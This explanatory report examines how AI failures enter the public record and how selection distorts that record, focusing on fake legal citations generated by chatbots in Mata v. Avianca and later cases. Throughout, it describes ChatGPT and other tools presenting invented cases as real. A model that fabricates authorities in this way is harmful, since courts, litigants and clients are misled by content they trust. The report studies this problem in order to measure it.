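# How much AI failure reaches the public, and how selection distorts the record

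## What has to happen before an AI failure becomes public?

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system's output or action is wrong or harmful in use, whether or not anyone notices. Most public knowledge of such failures comes from court orders, regulators' databases, news reports and incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms. These sources include only failures that somebody noticed, blamed on AI, wrote down and disclosed. The reported fraction is the number of failures in a public record divided by the number that occurred. It is unknown for most kinds of AI failure because nobody has counted the failures that left no record. It is easier to establish how a failure enters the public record, and a lawsuit over an injured knee shows each step.

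### Six cases that did not exist

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck him on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers opposed that motion with a brief that cited precedents in his favor. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, had taken the precedents from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Six of them did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which the brief cited as a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court.

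Avianca's lawyers discovered the problem when they looked for the cases. On 15 March they told the court that they had been "unable to locate" most of them, and named seven. Mata's lawyers neither withdrew the brief nor explained it. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, searched too and could not find several of the cases. On 11 and 12 April he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. The clerk of the appeals court then confirmed to Castel that no party called Varghese had appeared there since 2010, when its electronic filing system began. On 4 May, in a written order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), Castel listed six apparently bogus decisions and called the situation an "unprecedented circumstance". Schwartz did not admit to using ChatGPT until 25 May.

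All these papers were on a public docket, and by late May lawyers were sharing them on Twitter and the New York Times had run the story. Simon Willison, who has no legal training, pieced together a full timeline from the docket in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023). Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to fill, have filed 58 reports, nearly all of them press articles, under *Incident 541*. They date the incident 4 May, the day of Castel's order, nine weeks after the false brief.

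*Mata v. Avianca* could easily have stayed obscure. In his sanctions opinion of 22 June, Judge Castel wrote that if the lawyers had come clean soon after the March reply or the April orders, "the record now would look quite different". A prompt apology would probably have left only a short exchange in the file of a minor injury suit. Being first does not explain the case's fame either, since eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) pointed to a ruling eight days older in researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI-invented content.

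### The six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters that a failure must pass through to appear in a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

Detection means that somebody notices the harm. Hospital data provide a good measure of how often harm goes unnoticed, though they cover patient harm in general, not AI in particular. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the medical records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, found 299 harms, and then asked the hospitals what they knew. HHS OIG's 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that the hospitals' own systems had missed about half, in many cases because staff did not regard the event as harm. Software's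 failure to give a warning would presumably be even harder to spot, since nothing visible happens at the moment of failure.

Even a glaring error may not be attributed to AI. In 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out mistakes, as the ABA Journal reported in *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. The rulings misquoted state law and named people who had no part in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. After the committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, wrote to ask, both judges confirmed that staff had used AI tools. Neals's letter, which Reuters quoted in *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025), attributed the release of his draft to "human error". If nobody had asked about AI, the mistakes might have passed for ordinary carelessness.

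For a failure to be counted, someone must record it and the record must survive. Grassley also asked the judges to put their original orders back on the docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. If a corrected ruling simply replaces the faulty one, later readers can't see the error. In Mata, preserving the fake text caused a different problem. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion as a warning, and the legal research services Westlaw and Lexis at first included the invented decision as searchable text, with links to the further fake cases it cited. Both removed it within days, a law librarian recalls in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

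Once a failure is recorded, the record has to reach someone who will report it. Hospitals answered the inspector general's survey about 266 of the 299 patient harms and had captured 94 of them, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those 94 to an outside body. They reported five of the 15 and voluntarily reported another seven harms. The unreported harms include two that contributed to patients' deaths. The count leaves out reports to patient safety organizations, which federal law protects from disclosure, so outside bodies may have learned of somewhat more than these twelve cases.

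Companies also disclose little. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the US-registered companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%). The figure is low partly because the law requires companies to disclose in these filings only what a reasonable investor would care about.

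Whether an AI failure is recorded depends on which sources a database uses. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, two of the best-known collections, draw mainly on news articles. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five times AI-invented material embarrassed governments, and press coverage of this kind means a government office's mistake can be added to a database. If a ministry finds an invented study in its own report and quietly deletes it before any reporter asks about it, neither collection is likely to record the mistake.

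Finally, a report has to fall within a database's scope. Charlotin's database covers court decisions, 2,184 of them by October 2026 according to Vaquill AI (2026), and Charlotin states that it does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. It therefore excludes an invented case that a lawyer withdraws before the judge rules on it, even if the docket documents it well. Whether a failure is in scope can also depend on whether it can be attributed to AI. The OECD's *Utah Lawyer Sanctioned for AI-Generated False Legal Citations* (2025) begins its stated reason for listing the event with the explicit use of ChatGPT. The same brief would be harder to classify if no one had admitted how it was produced.

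The filters do not always apply in this order. Mata's brief was a public record from the day his lawyers filed it, two weeks before anyone detected a problem. Litigation makes recording and much of disclosure nearly automatic, and the opposing side has a motive to check the filings. Most hospitals and government offices have no equivalent of Avianca's lawyers checking their work, which may be one reason so many documented AI failures come from courts.

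### The reported fraction as a product

The funnel translates into a short formula:

reported fraction = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₁ is the share of all failures that somebody detects, p₂ is the share of detected failures that somebody attributes to AI, and p₃ is the share of those attributed failures that leave a lasting record. The remaining factors cover disclosure, capture and scope in the same way. Each factor after p₁ is a conditional probability that applies only to failures that have passed every earlier filter.

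Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 failures occur and that each filter lets through 70% of what reaches it. Detection leaves 700, attribution 490, recording 343, disclosure 240, capture 168 and scope 118. Each filter lets most failures through, but together they remove 88%. If one filter let everything through, the final total would rise only to 168, while if one let through just 7%, it would fall to 12.

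An error is much more likely to be recorded once it has been detected, because opposing counsel will put in writing any error they spot. Multiplying the overall rates of detection and recording ignores this link and gives too low an answer. If the same 700 of 1,000 failures were both detected and recorded, 700 would remain, but multiplying the two 70% rates would give 490.

The hospital study provides figures for part of such a chain. Hospitals captured 94 of 266 harms, about 35%, and reported 12 of those 94 to outside bodies, about 13%. Outside bodies therefore received reports of 4.5% of the harms. (The inspector general's national estimate is that hospitals missed 49% of harms, lower than the 65% these counts imply, and the memorandum does not explain the difference.) The calculation is possible because reviewers read patients' records without waiting for a complaint. Without an audit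 of that kind, there is no denominator, meaning no total to compare the reported cases with.

### Why selection is worse than undercounting

If every failure were equally likely to enter the record, the record would be small, but its mix of failures would resemble the real mix, apart from random variation. Anyone who knew what fraction of failures was reported could then scale up the counts. This doesn't work under selection, where some kinds of failure are more likely to enter the record than others. A second set of invented numbers shows how much selection can distort the record.

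| Kind of failure (invented numbers) | Occurred | Chance of entry | In the record | Share of all failures | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 100 | 1 in 2 | 50 | 1% | 83% |
| Diffuse | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99% | 17% |

A reader of this record would conclude that AI failures are mostly dramatic. Knowing that 60 of the 10,100 failures were reported would not correct that impression. Dividing both rows by that fraction gives the right total but produces an estimate of about 8,400 dramatic failures, when only 100 occurred. Correcting the record requires a separate reported fraction for each kind of failure, and the fraction for diffuse failures is harder to get.

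The recorded ratio of dramatic to diffuse failures equals the true ratio multiplied by how many times likelier dramatic failures are to enter the record. Here the true ratio is 1 to 100 and dramatic failures are 500 times likelier to enter, so the recorded ratio is 5 to 1. The factor of 500 can build up from a much smaller advantage at each of the six filters. It results if dramatic failures pass each filter about 89% of the time and diffuse ones about 32%. Mengesha and colleagues likewise write that reporting biases "compound multiplicatively".

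They also describe which failures are more likely to be included. A fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates has a high chance of inclusion. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has a low chance, because the harm is spread across many people, no claimant can afford to sue, and the lender may replace the system before anyone identifies the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly argues that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that someone could report.

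Those judgements come from people who work with the databases and seem sound, but they don't measure what is missing. Allmendinger and colleagues did measure a difference at one filter, company filings. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false output or security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. This was a lenient test, because mentioning a type of risk discloses much less than reporting an incident.

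The share of AI failures that becomes public can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public attention brings in more reports, while incidents may draw less coverage as AI becomes routine. A rise or fall in the count may therefore partly reflect changes in news coverage. Addressing this problem requires estimating harm separately from exposure, the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred.

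### The channels

Failures that do become public arrive through a handful of channels, which often feed one another.

- Court orders: a judge describes the failure in a ruling that anyone can read.
- Regulators' databases: companies or professionals report crashes, injuries or malfunctions, and the regulator publishes some of the reports.
- News: journalists find a failure or amplify one that somebody else found.
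- Lawsuits: people who say that AI harmed them put their allegations on file before any court has tested them, as in the wrongful-death suits over chatbots.
- Auditors: inspectors check every item or a sample, whether or not anybody has complained.
- Freedom-of-information requests: outsiders ask a public body for documents, which works only if it kept some.
- Whistleblowers and other confidential sources: Reuters had reported the AI research in Neals's ruling from "a person familiar with the circumstances", as the story in TribLive recalls, before his letter became public.
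- Developers' own disclosures: OpenAI announced in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that companies investing more in detection find more violations, so a diligent developer can look worse than a negligent one.

Laws that require companies to report AI failures do not necessarily make those failures public. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that no body has a mandate to pool or publish those reports. Neither California's law on frontier AI developers nor the New York law that takes effect in 2027 requires public disclosure. Under any of the three laws, a failure can be detected, attributed, recorded and reported to officials without reaching the public.

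## How many invented citations in court filings are caught and recorded?

Nobody seems to have measured what fraction of invented citations in court filings gets reported, though court filings should be one of the easier places to measure it. Most are public, a citation either leads to a real case or it doesn't, and opposing lawyers have a reason to look it up. The available figures are counts of rulings in which a judge wrote about an invented citation, and the count that almost everyone quotes comes from a list that one researcher in Paris keeps.

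### Charlotin's list

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, had built a database of nearly 200,000 legal citations for his doctorate. In April 2025, while discussing the limits of language models in law, he realized how little data there was on hallucinations, the false content that such models present as fact. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) quotes him as wanting "to be sure that hallucinations were actually an issue".

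Charlotin lists a ruling when the court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material that AI made up. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, and calls this a "judgment call". In a snapshot of the list from January 2026, 44 of the 50 newest rulings have the word "Implied" where the name of the AI tool would go, and only three name a product. Judges seem to usually infer AI use from the made-up material itself.

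The list is also slightly broader than its rule. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented litigant but did not decide whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through a citation checker he had developed, found at least two hallucinations, and listed the case.

Other lists use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed cases, and reached 100 for the UK in October 2026. The criteria can determine whether a case is counted. On 4 December 2026, for example, Nebraska's supreme court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them and denied having used generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not decide where they came from. Axis Intelligence, which tracks AI incidents, listed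 the case anyway, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), but it would probably not qualify under Charlotin's general rule.

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Many referrals come from lawyers who set Lexis alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and "nonexistent cases", according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*. Ten of the 50 January entries credit an outside contributor by name, and nine of those credit the same person. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is strongest for the United States, where court information is easier to get.

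Errors in the entries themselves look minor. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reviewed 117 US entries involving lawyers in 2025 and dropped three. Two involved people representing themselves whom the list had labelled as lawyers, and one was a duplicate.

The total counts rulings about bad AI-generated material, not invented citations. Each entry is one ruling, however many inventions it covers, and one from January 2026 covers six fabricated cases. Some entries don't involve a nonexistent case at all. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that 933 of the 2,203 matters on the list in October 2026 involved a real authority that a party had cited for something it does not support, though some of those filings also contained invented cases.

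### How the count grew

The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gives 129 cases in 12 countries around the end of May 2025, more than 30 of which Charlotin had added that month. By 29 December the total was 712, and about 90% of those decisions dated from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin was then adding five or six cases a day, up from two or three in September, and said keeping up was "starting to feel a bit too much". Charlotin's list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,203 in October, 1,264 of them from 2026. The newest figure, from Robert, is 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

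Langham (2026) found 11 US cases from 2023, 37 from 2024, 524 from 2025 and 668 from 2026 up to late July. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), a separate analysis of opinions and orders, found a sevenfold increase during 2025, so the growth is not just a product of Charlotin's effort.

Charlotin's list keeps gaining old rulings as well as new ones. If 1,264 of the 2,203 matters listed in October dated from 2026, then 939 dated from earlier years, but the list had only 712 in the last days of December 2025. So roughly 230 rulings, almost a quarter of the pre-2026 total, reached him after the year had ended (a handful may date from its final two days). This delay affects the most recent figures, which seem to show a decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November.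 Late arrivals will probably raise all four counts, and the later quarters most. Charlotin credits better AI models for the fall, and he may be right, but the delay could explain part of it.

### Three counts of US rulings

Two commercial services, Lexis and Westlaw, provide a check on Charlotin's count because they place a warning at the top of any opinion that discusses a citation they suspect AI invented. A librarian at UNC Law Library counted the opinions with these warnings on 5 June 2026 and compared the results with Charlotin's US total for the start of that month.

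| List | Federal | State or territorial | Total | State share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 | 32% |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 | 24% |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 | 19% |

Charlotin's federal count is only about 12% higher than Westlaw's, but his state count is more than twice as high. Some of the state gap may come from differences in what each list treats as one case, but those differences would affect federal rulings too. More likely, all three lists cover federal opinions fairly thoroughly and state opinions much less completely.

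When two incomplete lists cover the same population, a method called capture–recapture can estimate how many items are on neither. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries marks. With two lists of rulings, let n₁ be the length of the first, n₂ the length of the second, m the number of rulings on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first (m/n₂) should roughly equal the share of all rulings that appear on the first (n₁/N). Setting the two shares equal and solving for N gives

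N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For Charlotin and Lexis, n₁ is 1,058 and n₂ is 889. Nobody appears to have published m, so the overlaps below are assumptions.

| Assumed overlap (m) | Share of Lexis's rulings that Charlotin has | Estimated total (N) | On at least one list | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 90% | 1,176 | 1,147 | 29 |
| 600 | 67% | 1,568 | 1,347 | 221 |

If the overlap is a quarter smaller, the estimated number of rulings missed by both lists rises from 29 to 221. The real overlap would be worth finding, and anyone with a Lexis subscription and Charlotin's downloadable spreadsheet could do it in a few days.

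The answer would probably still be too low, because the lists are not independent. Charlotin's contributors search Lexis, so his list is more likely to include a ruling if Lexis holds it. That raises m and lowers N. In the extreme case, if he had found all 889 Lexis rulings through Lexis, the overlap would be complete and the formula would give 1,058, his own total, as though his list were missing nothing.

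Mixing rulings that are easy to find with ones that are hard to find has a similar effect. Suppose the overlap of 800 consists of 640 federal rulings and 160 state ones. Estimating the two groups separately gives about 757 federal and 459 state rulings, or 1,216 in total, compared with 1,176 when they are pooled. The state estimate would be 35% higher than Charlotin's state count. Splitting the state rulings into appeals and trials might raise the total again.

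Even with these refinements, N estimates only the number of written opinions that mention an invented citation. Both lists consist of written rulings, so an invented citation that no court noticed could not appear on either, and the overlap between the lists can't show how many such citations exist. The same is true of orders that exist only on paper in a county courthouse.

### Filings that leave no ruling

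Eugene Volokh, a law professor, searched Westlaw in March 2025 for court opinions that mentioned likely AI-hallucinated material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* lists eight opinions from federal trial courts, two from state appeal courts and one from a state trial court. Volokh called this "likely just the tip of the iceberg" because state trial courts hear the overwhelming majority of American cases, but their opinions rarely get onto Westlaw. He inferred that many more state trial judges had mentioned invented citations in rulings he couldn't search, and that still more inventions had gone unmentioned or unnoticed.

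The imbalance was still there ten months later. Of the 50 newest rulings in Charlotin's January 2026 snapshot, 44 came from American courts, and only three of those rulings were from state trial courts. Part of the reason may be that state trial courts handle many small cases in which nobody files a brief with citations, which would make invented citations rarer per case. But that seems unlikely to account for such a low share.

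A judge can write about an invented citation only if somebody notices it. Opposing lawyers often do, as Bloomberg Government reports, and judges sometimes find the fakes themselves. In Ars Technica's *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, Peter Henderson, who runs a Princeton research group on law and language models, says that a few invented citations probably go overlooked, and that this may happen more in courts with heavy caseloads and a less adversarial process.

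Even when both sides have lawyers, opponents do not reliably catch invented citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, the court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 over hallucinated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, because that side's lawyers should have caught the errors. Clio, which sells legal software, includes the case in its guide *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi punished four lawyers and canceled a civil trial because both sides had cited invented cases, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026).

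In many cases, there is no opponent to check the citations. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the court can grant a default judgment, and the plaintiff wins without a contest. American courts review millions of these each year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had granted one. It found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 32% had errors that should have been corrected before judgment. Although the audit did not concern AI or citations, it shows that a busy court approves faulty papers at a substantial rate when nobody argues against them, and there is little reason to expect it to catch invented citations more reliably.

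Some invented citations get past the judge and into the court's own orders. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* reports that a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. The case, *Campos v. Munoz*, came to light because a higher court wrote about it. If nobody appeals, a similar order is likely to stay in the file with its false citations uncorrected.

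A judge who spots a fake citation can still leave it out of the ruling. Judges often disregard weak arguments, and an invented citation on a minor point may not seem worth mentioning. In July 2026 Hala Jarbou, the chief judge of a federal court in Michigan, wrote that the government had likely cited an AI-generated case in an immigration matter, but she imposed no sanction. Her remark makes the case eligible under Charlotin's rule. If she had ignored the citation and decided the motion on other grounds, the filing would not have appeared on any of the three lists.

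Lawyers sometimes correct invented citations before a judge gets involved. Clio's guide describes a lawyer who found hallucinated citations in an opponent's brief and told him privately. He threatened to seek sanctions if she was wrong, but about a week later he filed a corrected brief without mentioning the change. The story is secondhand and Clio gives no names, but professional courtesy encourages this kind of private correction, and the guide recommends it. Both versions of the brief may remain on the docket, but only someone who compared them would see what had happened. A settlement has much the same effect, because the court never has to rule on the brief.

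There is no good evidence on how common each of these outcomes is. After reading many of the recorded cases, the UNC librarian wrote that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught" and the court reported it.

### One case in 42,000?

Clio's guide also contains the best-known argument that the problem is tiny. It compares 955 American cases from Charlotin's database with roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, a figure from the docket service Docket Alarm. That is about one case in 42,000, or 0.002%. Those cases include some 200 million filings, so the rate per filing would be about one in 210,000.

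The numerator was soon out of date. A later version of Clio's page raises Charlotin's worldwide total from 1,400 to 1,600 but leaves the American figure at 955. Vaquill AI reported that the American count was 1,492 by 10 October 2026. If the number of cases had stayed the same, the rate would be about one in 27,000. That is also tiny, so the correction matters little to the argument.

A more serious weakness is that the two numbers cover different kinds of cases. The 955 cases come largely from federal courts and from opinions in legal databases. The 40 million are mostly state cases, few of which could have produced such an opinion. Official statistics allow a rough comparison for the federal courts alone. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) cites the Federal Judicial Caseload Statistics, which put the number of pending civil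 cases at 633,000 in 2025. Charlotin had recorded about 720 federal cases by June 2026, or one for every 880 pending.

That ratio overstates the rate. The 720 cases built up over three years and include some criminal cases, whereas the 633,000 are civil cases open at one time, and many others opened and closed during the period. Even if the federal courts handled three times that number, the rate would be about one in 2,600, some 16 times Clio's figure. If state courts account for 35 million of the 40 million cases, Charlotin's 340 state rulings amount to about one in 100,000, which is below Clio's figure. Clio's single average hides this difference between federal and state courts. Either litigants in state courts invent citations dozens of times less often per case, or most of their invented citations go unrecorded. Both are probably true to some degree.

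Clio acknowledges that its figure counts only the invented citations that somebody caught, and that its denominator includes every filing, even those prepared without AI. Those filings can't contain AI hallucinations, so the relevant denominator is the number of AI-assisted filings.

Estimates of how many court filings are written with AI are very uncertain. An industry survey cited in Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) found that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work, but a lawyer who uses a chatbot for email may not use it to draft briefs. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, almost none of the complaints examined from 2022 looked AI-assisted, but over a third of those from 2026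 did. The study also found that a detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers based their own estimate on a more careful calibration, using filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI text.

The table below applies both of Clio's caveats to its one-in-42,000 figure. The reported fractions are invented, because no one knows the real one.

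| Share of cases with AI-assisted filings | If the record has every invention | If it has 1 in 10 | If it has 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 420 |
| One third | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 140 |
| One tenth | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 42 |

Counting only AI-assisted cases triples the rate if a third of cases are AI-assisted, and multiplies it by ten if a tenth are. The average share since January 2023 must be lower than the share in 2026, because almost nobody drafted with AI in early 2023. This correction will shrink toward nothing as AI use spreads. The correction for invented citations that go unreported need not shrink in the same way, and it could easily matter more.

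Charlotin's view is closer to Clio's than to Volokh's. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. That is a fair description of what judges have written, because 2,334 rulings in three and a half years is a small number for the world's courts. Whether it is also true of what litigants have filed depends on the fraction that is reported. Invented citations would be a curiosity at one case in 42,000 but a routine hazard at one in 42.

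### No audit, and a question that nobody asked

Researchers could answer much of this question by taking a random sample of court filings, looking up every citation, and counting those they can't find. No one seems to have done this, although researchers have done something similar for medical papers on a very large scale.

AI tools for checking citations are good enough to try. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs and tested whether AI systems could find them. The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 and could search legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its alarms were correct. Half of those excerpts contained planted errors, so the proportion of false alarms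 would presumably be higher in ordinary filings. An auditor could tolerate these false alarms, because the hardest errors to judge were subtle ones such as wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues report that the system missed no citations to nonexistent cases, and a person can check each alarm by looking for the case.

Auditors would also need a sample from before ChatGPT, when invented cases were rare but mistyped citations were not. When Liu and colleagues ran their system on briefs from 2012 to 2021, it found more than ten errors that the human authors had missed, including a volume number of 216 that should have been 276. A reader who looked up that citation would not find the case, and might well blame AI if the brief were from 2026.

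A modest sample would be enough. If auditors checked 3,000 randomly chosen briefs and found no invented citations, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one brief in 1,000 contains one. That would rule out much of the upper end of the range. The main obstacle is probably access, because a fair sample would have to include state trial courts, and many of the opinions auditors would need to check citations against are behind paywalls.

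Surveying judges would take less work. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and 112 answered. They asked which AI tools the judges used and for what, whether the judges had received training, what rules they set for their staff, and whether they felt optimistic or concerned, but not how often invented citations turned up in filings or what the judges did about them. No other survey seems to have covered those last two questions. State judges may be harder to survey, since a survey of 135 judges in San Diego County got replies from only 10% to 12%, according to Broadband Breakfast.

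A few federal judges raised the subject anyway when Jaitley and colleagues invited comments. One had seen "numerous false citations in briefs filed by attorneys and particularly pro se litigants". Another was considering using AI to check whether the cases in filed pleadings were real, which would increase the number caught even if litigants' behavior stayed the same. Neither comment includes how many of the false citations ended up in a ruling. Asking judges on the same form how many such filings they had seen in the past year, and how many they had mentioned in writing, would have produced a first estimate.

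## Who gets caught citing invented cases, and which errors slip through?

In October 2025 Charlotin's list held 160 American cases in which the suspect material came from a pro se litigant (someone without a lawyer) and 114 in which it came from a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn found in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) that most of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. Small firms may misuse AI more than large ones, but differences in who checks their work and in what happens after a mistake could produce much the same record.

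### Solo lawyers, small firms and ChatGPT

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, read the court orders, dated June 2023 to early October 2025. She noted which side had filed the suspect material and looked up how many lawyers worked at the firm responsible. Some cases involved more than one firm, so she had 129 entries for the 114 cases. Solo practices account for 65 entries and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers for 51, together 90% of the total. Another 11 entries are larger firms, including two with more than 1,000 lawyers, and the remaining two are government offices.

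Of the 114 cases, the plaintiff's lawyers had filed the material in 64 (56%) and the defendant's lawyers in 35 (31%). The other 15 were mostly matters such as bankruptcies and family disputes. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved a version of ChatGPT.

Pfefferkorn sums up the typical offender as "a small or solo law practice using ChatGPT in a plaintiff's-side representation". This is a good description of the lawyers whom judges have written about. Five lawyers appear more than once, including a family lawyer with four cases in 30 days, but counting each of them once would lower the small-firm share by less than a percentage point. The finding about ChatGPT is less certain, because 70% of the cases name no tool. Of the 34 that do, six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved Lexis's, so paying for a legal product doesn't guarantee that a lawyer will avoid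 trouble.

The sample is also getting old. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 361 American decisions involving lawyers from roughly the first nine months of 2026, and nobody seems to have sorted them by firm size.

### How many lawyers work in small firms?

A 90% share means little without knowing how much of the profession works in small or solo practices. Pfefferkorn mentions that these practices dominate the profession but gives no figure, and the available figures support opposite conclusions.

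Small firms make up about as much of Pfefferkorn's entries as their number would predict. Above the Law's *Stat of the Week: Small Law Is Huge* (2015) puts firms with 20 lawyers or fewer at 95% of all American law firms, slightly more than their share of the entries. But a firm with 900 lawyers files far more briefs than a firm with two, so this comparison favors small firms.

Counting lawyers is fairer. The State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* reports that 21% of the state's attorneys practice alone and 37% work in law firms. Of those in firms, 42% are in firms of 2 to 10 lawyers and 21% in firms of 11 to 50. Solo lawyers and those in firms of up to 10 therefore make up about 63% of the state's private practitioners, and including firms of up to 50 raises the share to 76%. The share for Pfefferkorn's cutoff of 25 lawyers falls between those two figures.

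Many of those lawyers never go to court, so litigators would be an even better comparison. The Duke Bolch Judicial Institute's *Survey of Members of Seven National Bar Organizations* (2019) received 503 responses, mostly from members of litigation groups, and 55% of the respondents worked alone or in firms of up to 25. They are not typical litigators, since about a quarter belonged to the American College of Trial Lawyers, which admits members by invitation.

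The table compares each figure with Pfefferkorn's entries. Leaving out the two government offices, small firms account for 116 of 127, or 91%.

| Comparison group | Small firms' share of the group | Recorded cases, small firms against larger ones |
|---|---|---|
| US law firms | 95% | About half as many per firm |
| California lawyers in private practice | 63% to 76% | 3 to 6 times as many per lawyer |
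| Members of seven bar groups | 55% | Up to 9 times as many per lawyer |

By the better measures, then, small-firm lawyers are overrepresented. The exact multiple is uncertain because it rests on 11 entries for larger firms and on data from one state or one unusual set of litigators. The ideal comparison would use the number of AI-assisted briefs filed by firms of each size, but nobody has counted them.

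### Why large firms might appear less often

The little evidence available suggests that small firms use AI less than larger ones. Smart Legal AI (2026), a blog, relays a Clio survey that found AI in use at 93% of mid-sized firms and among 71% of solo practitioners. Using AI need not mean drafting briefs with it, though, so the figures don't settle much. The kind of tool small firms use is a more plausible explanation than how much they use AI. A solo lawyer may rely on a general chatbot where a large firm pays for a product connected to a legal database. But this difference may matter less than it seems, since Pfefferkorn cites work by Stanford colleagues who found high levels of hallucination in the Lexis and Westlaw products too.

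Solo lawyers and large firms probably also differ in how much they check citations. A lawyer who works alone has no colleague to review a draft, while a large firm has junior lawyers who can look up every case, though it may not use them for this. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*, the national firm Gordon Rees adopted a rule requiring citation checks for every brief only around the time its own AI errors came to light.

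Both explanations assume that small firms file more bad citations, but small firms may also get caught more often. A solo plaintiffs' lawyer is often suing a company, and the company's lawyers can bill it for the hours they spend looking up his cases. Their own brief may go unchecked. This difference would fill the record with small firms and plaintiffs even if everyone made mistakes at the same rate, and it fits the 64-to-35 split between plaintiffs and defendants. Pfefferkorn did not record the size of the opposing firms, so we can't tell from her data whether small firms appear less often when they face each other.

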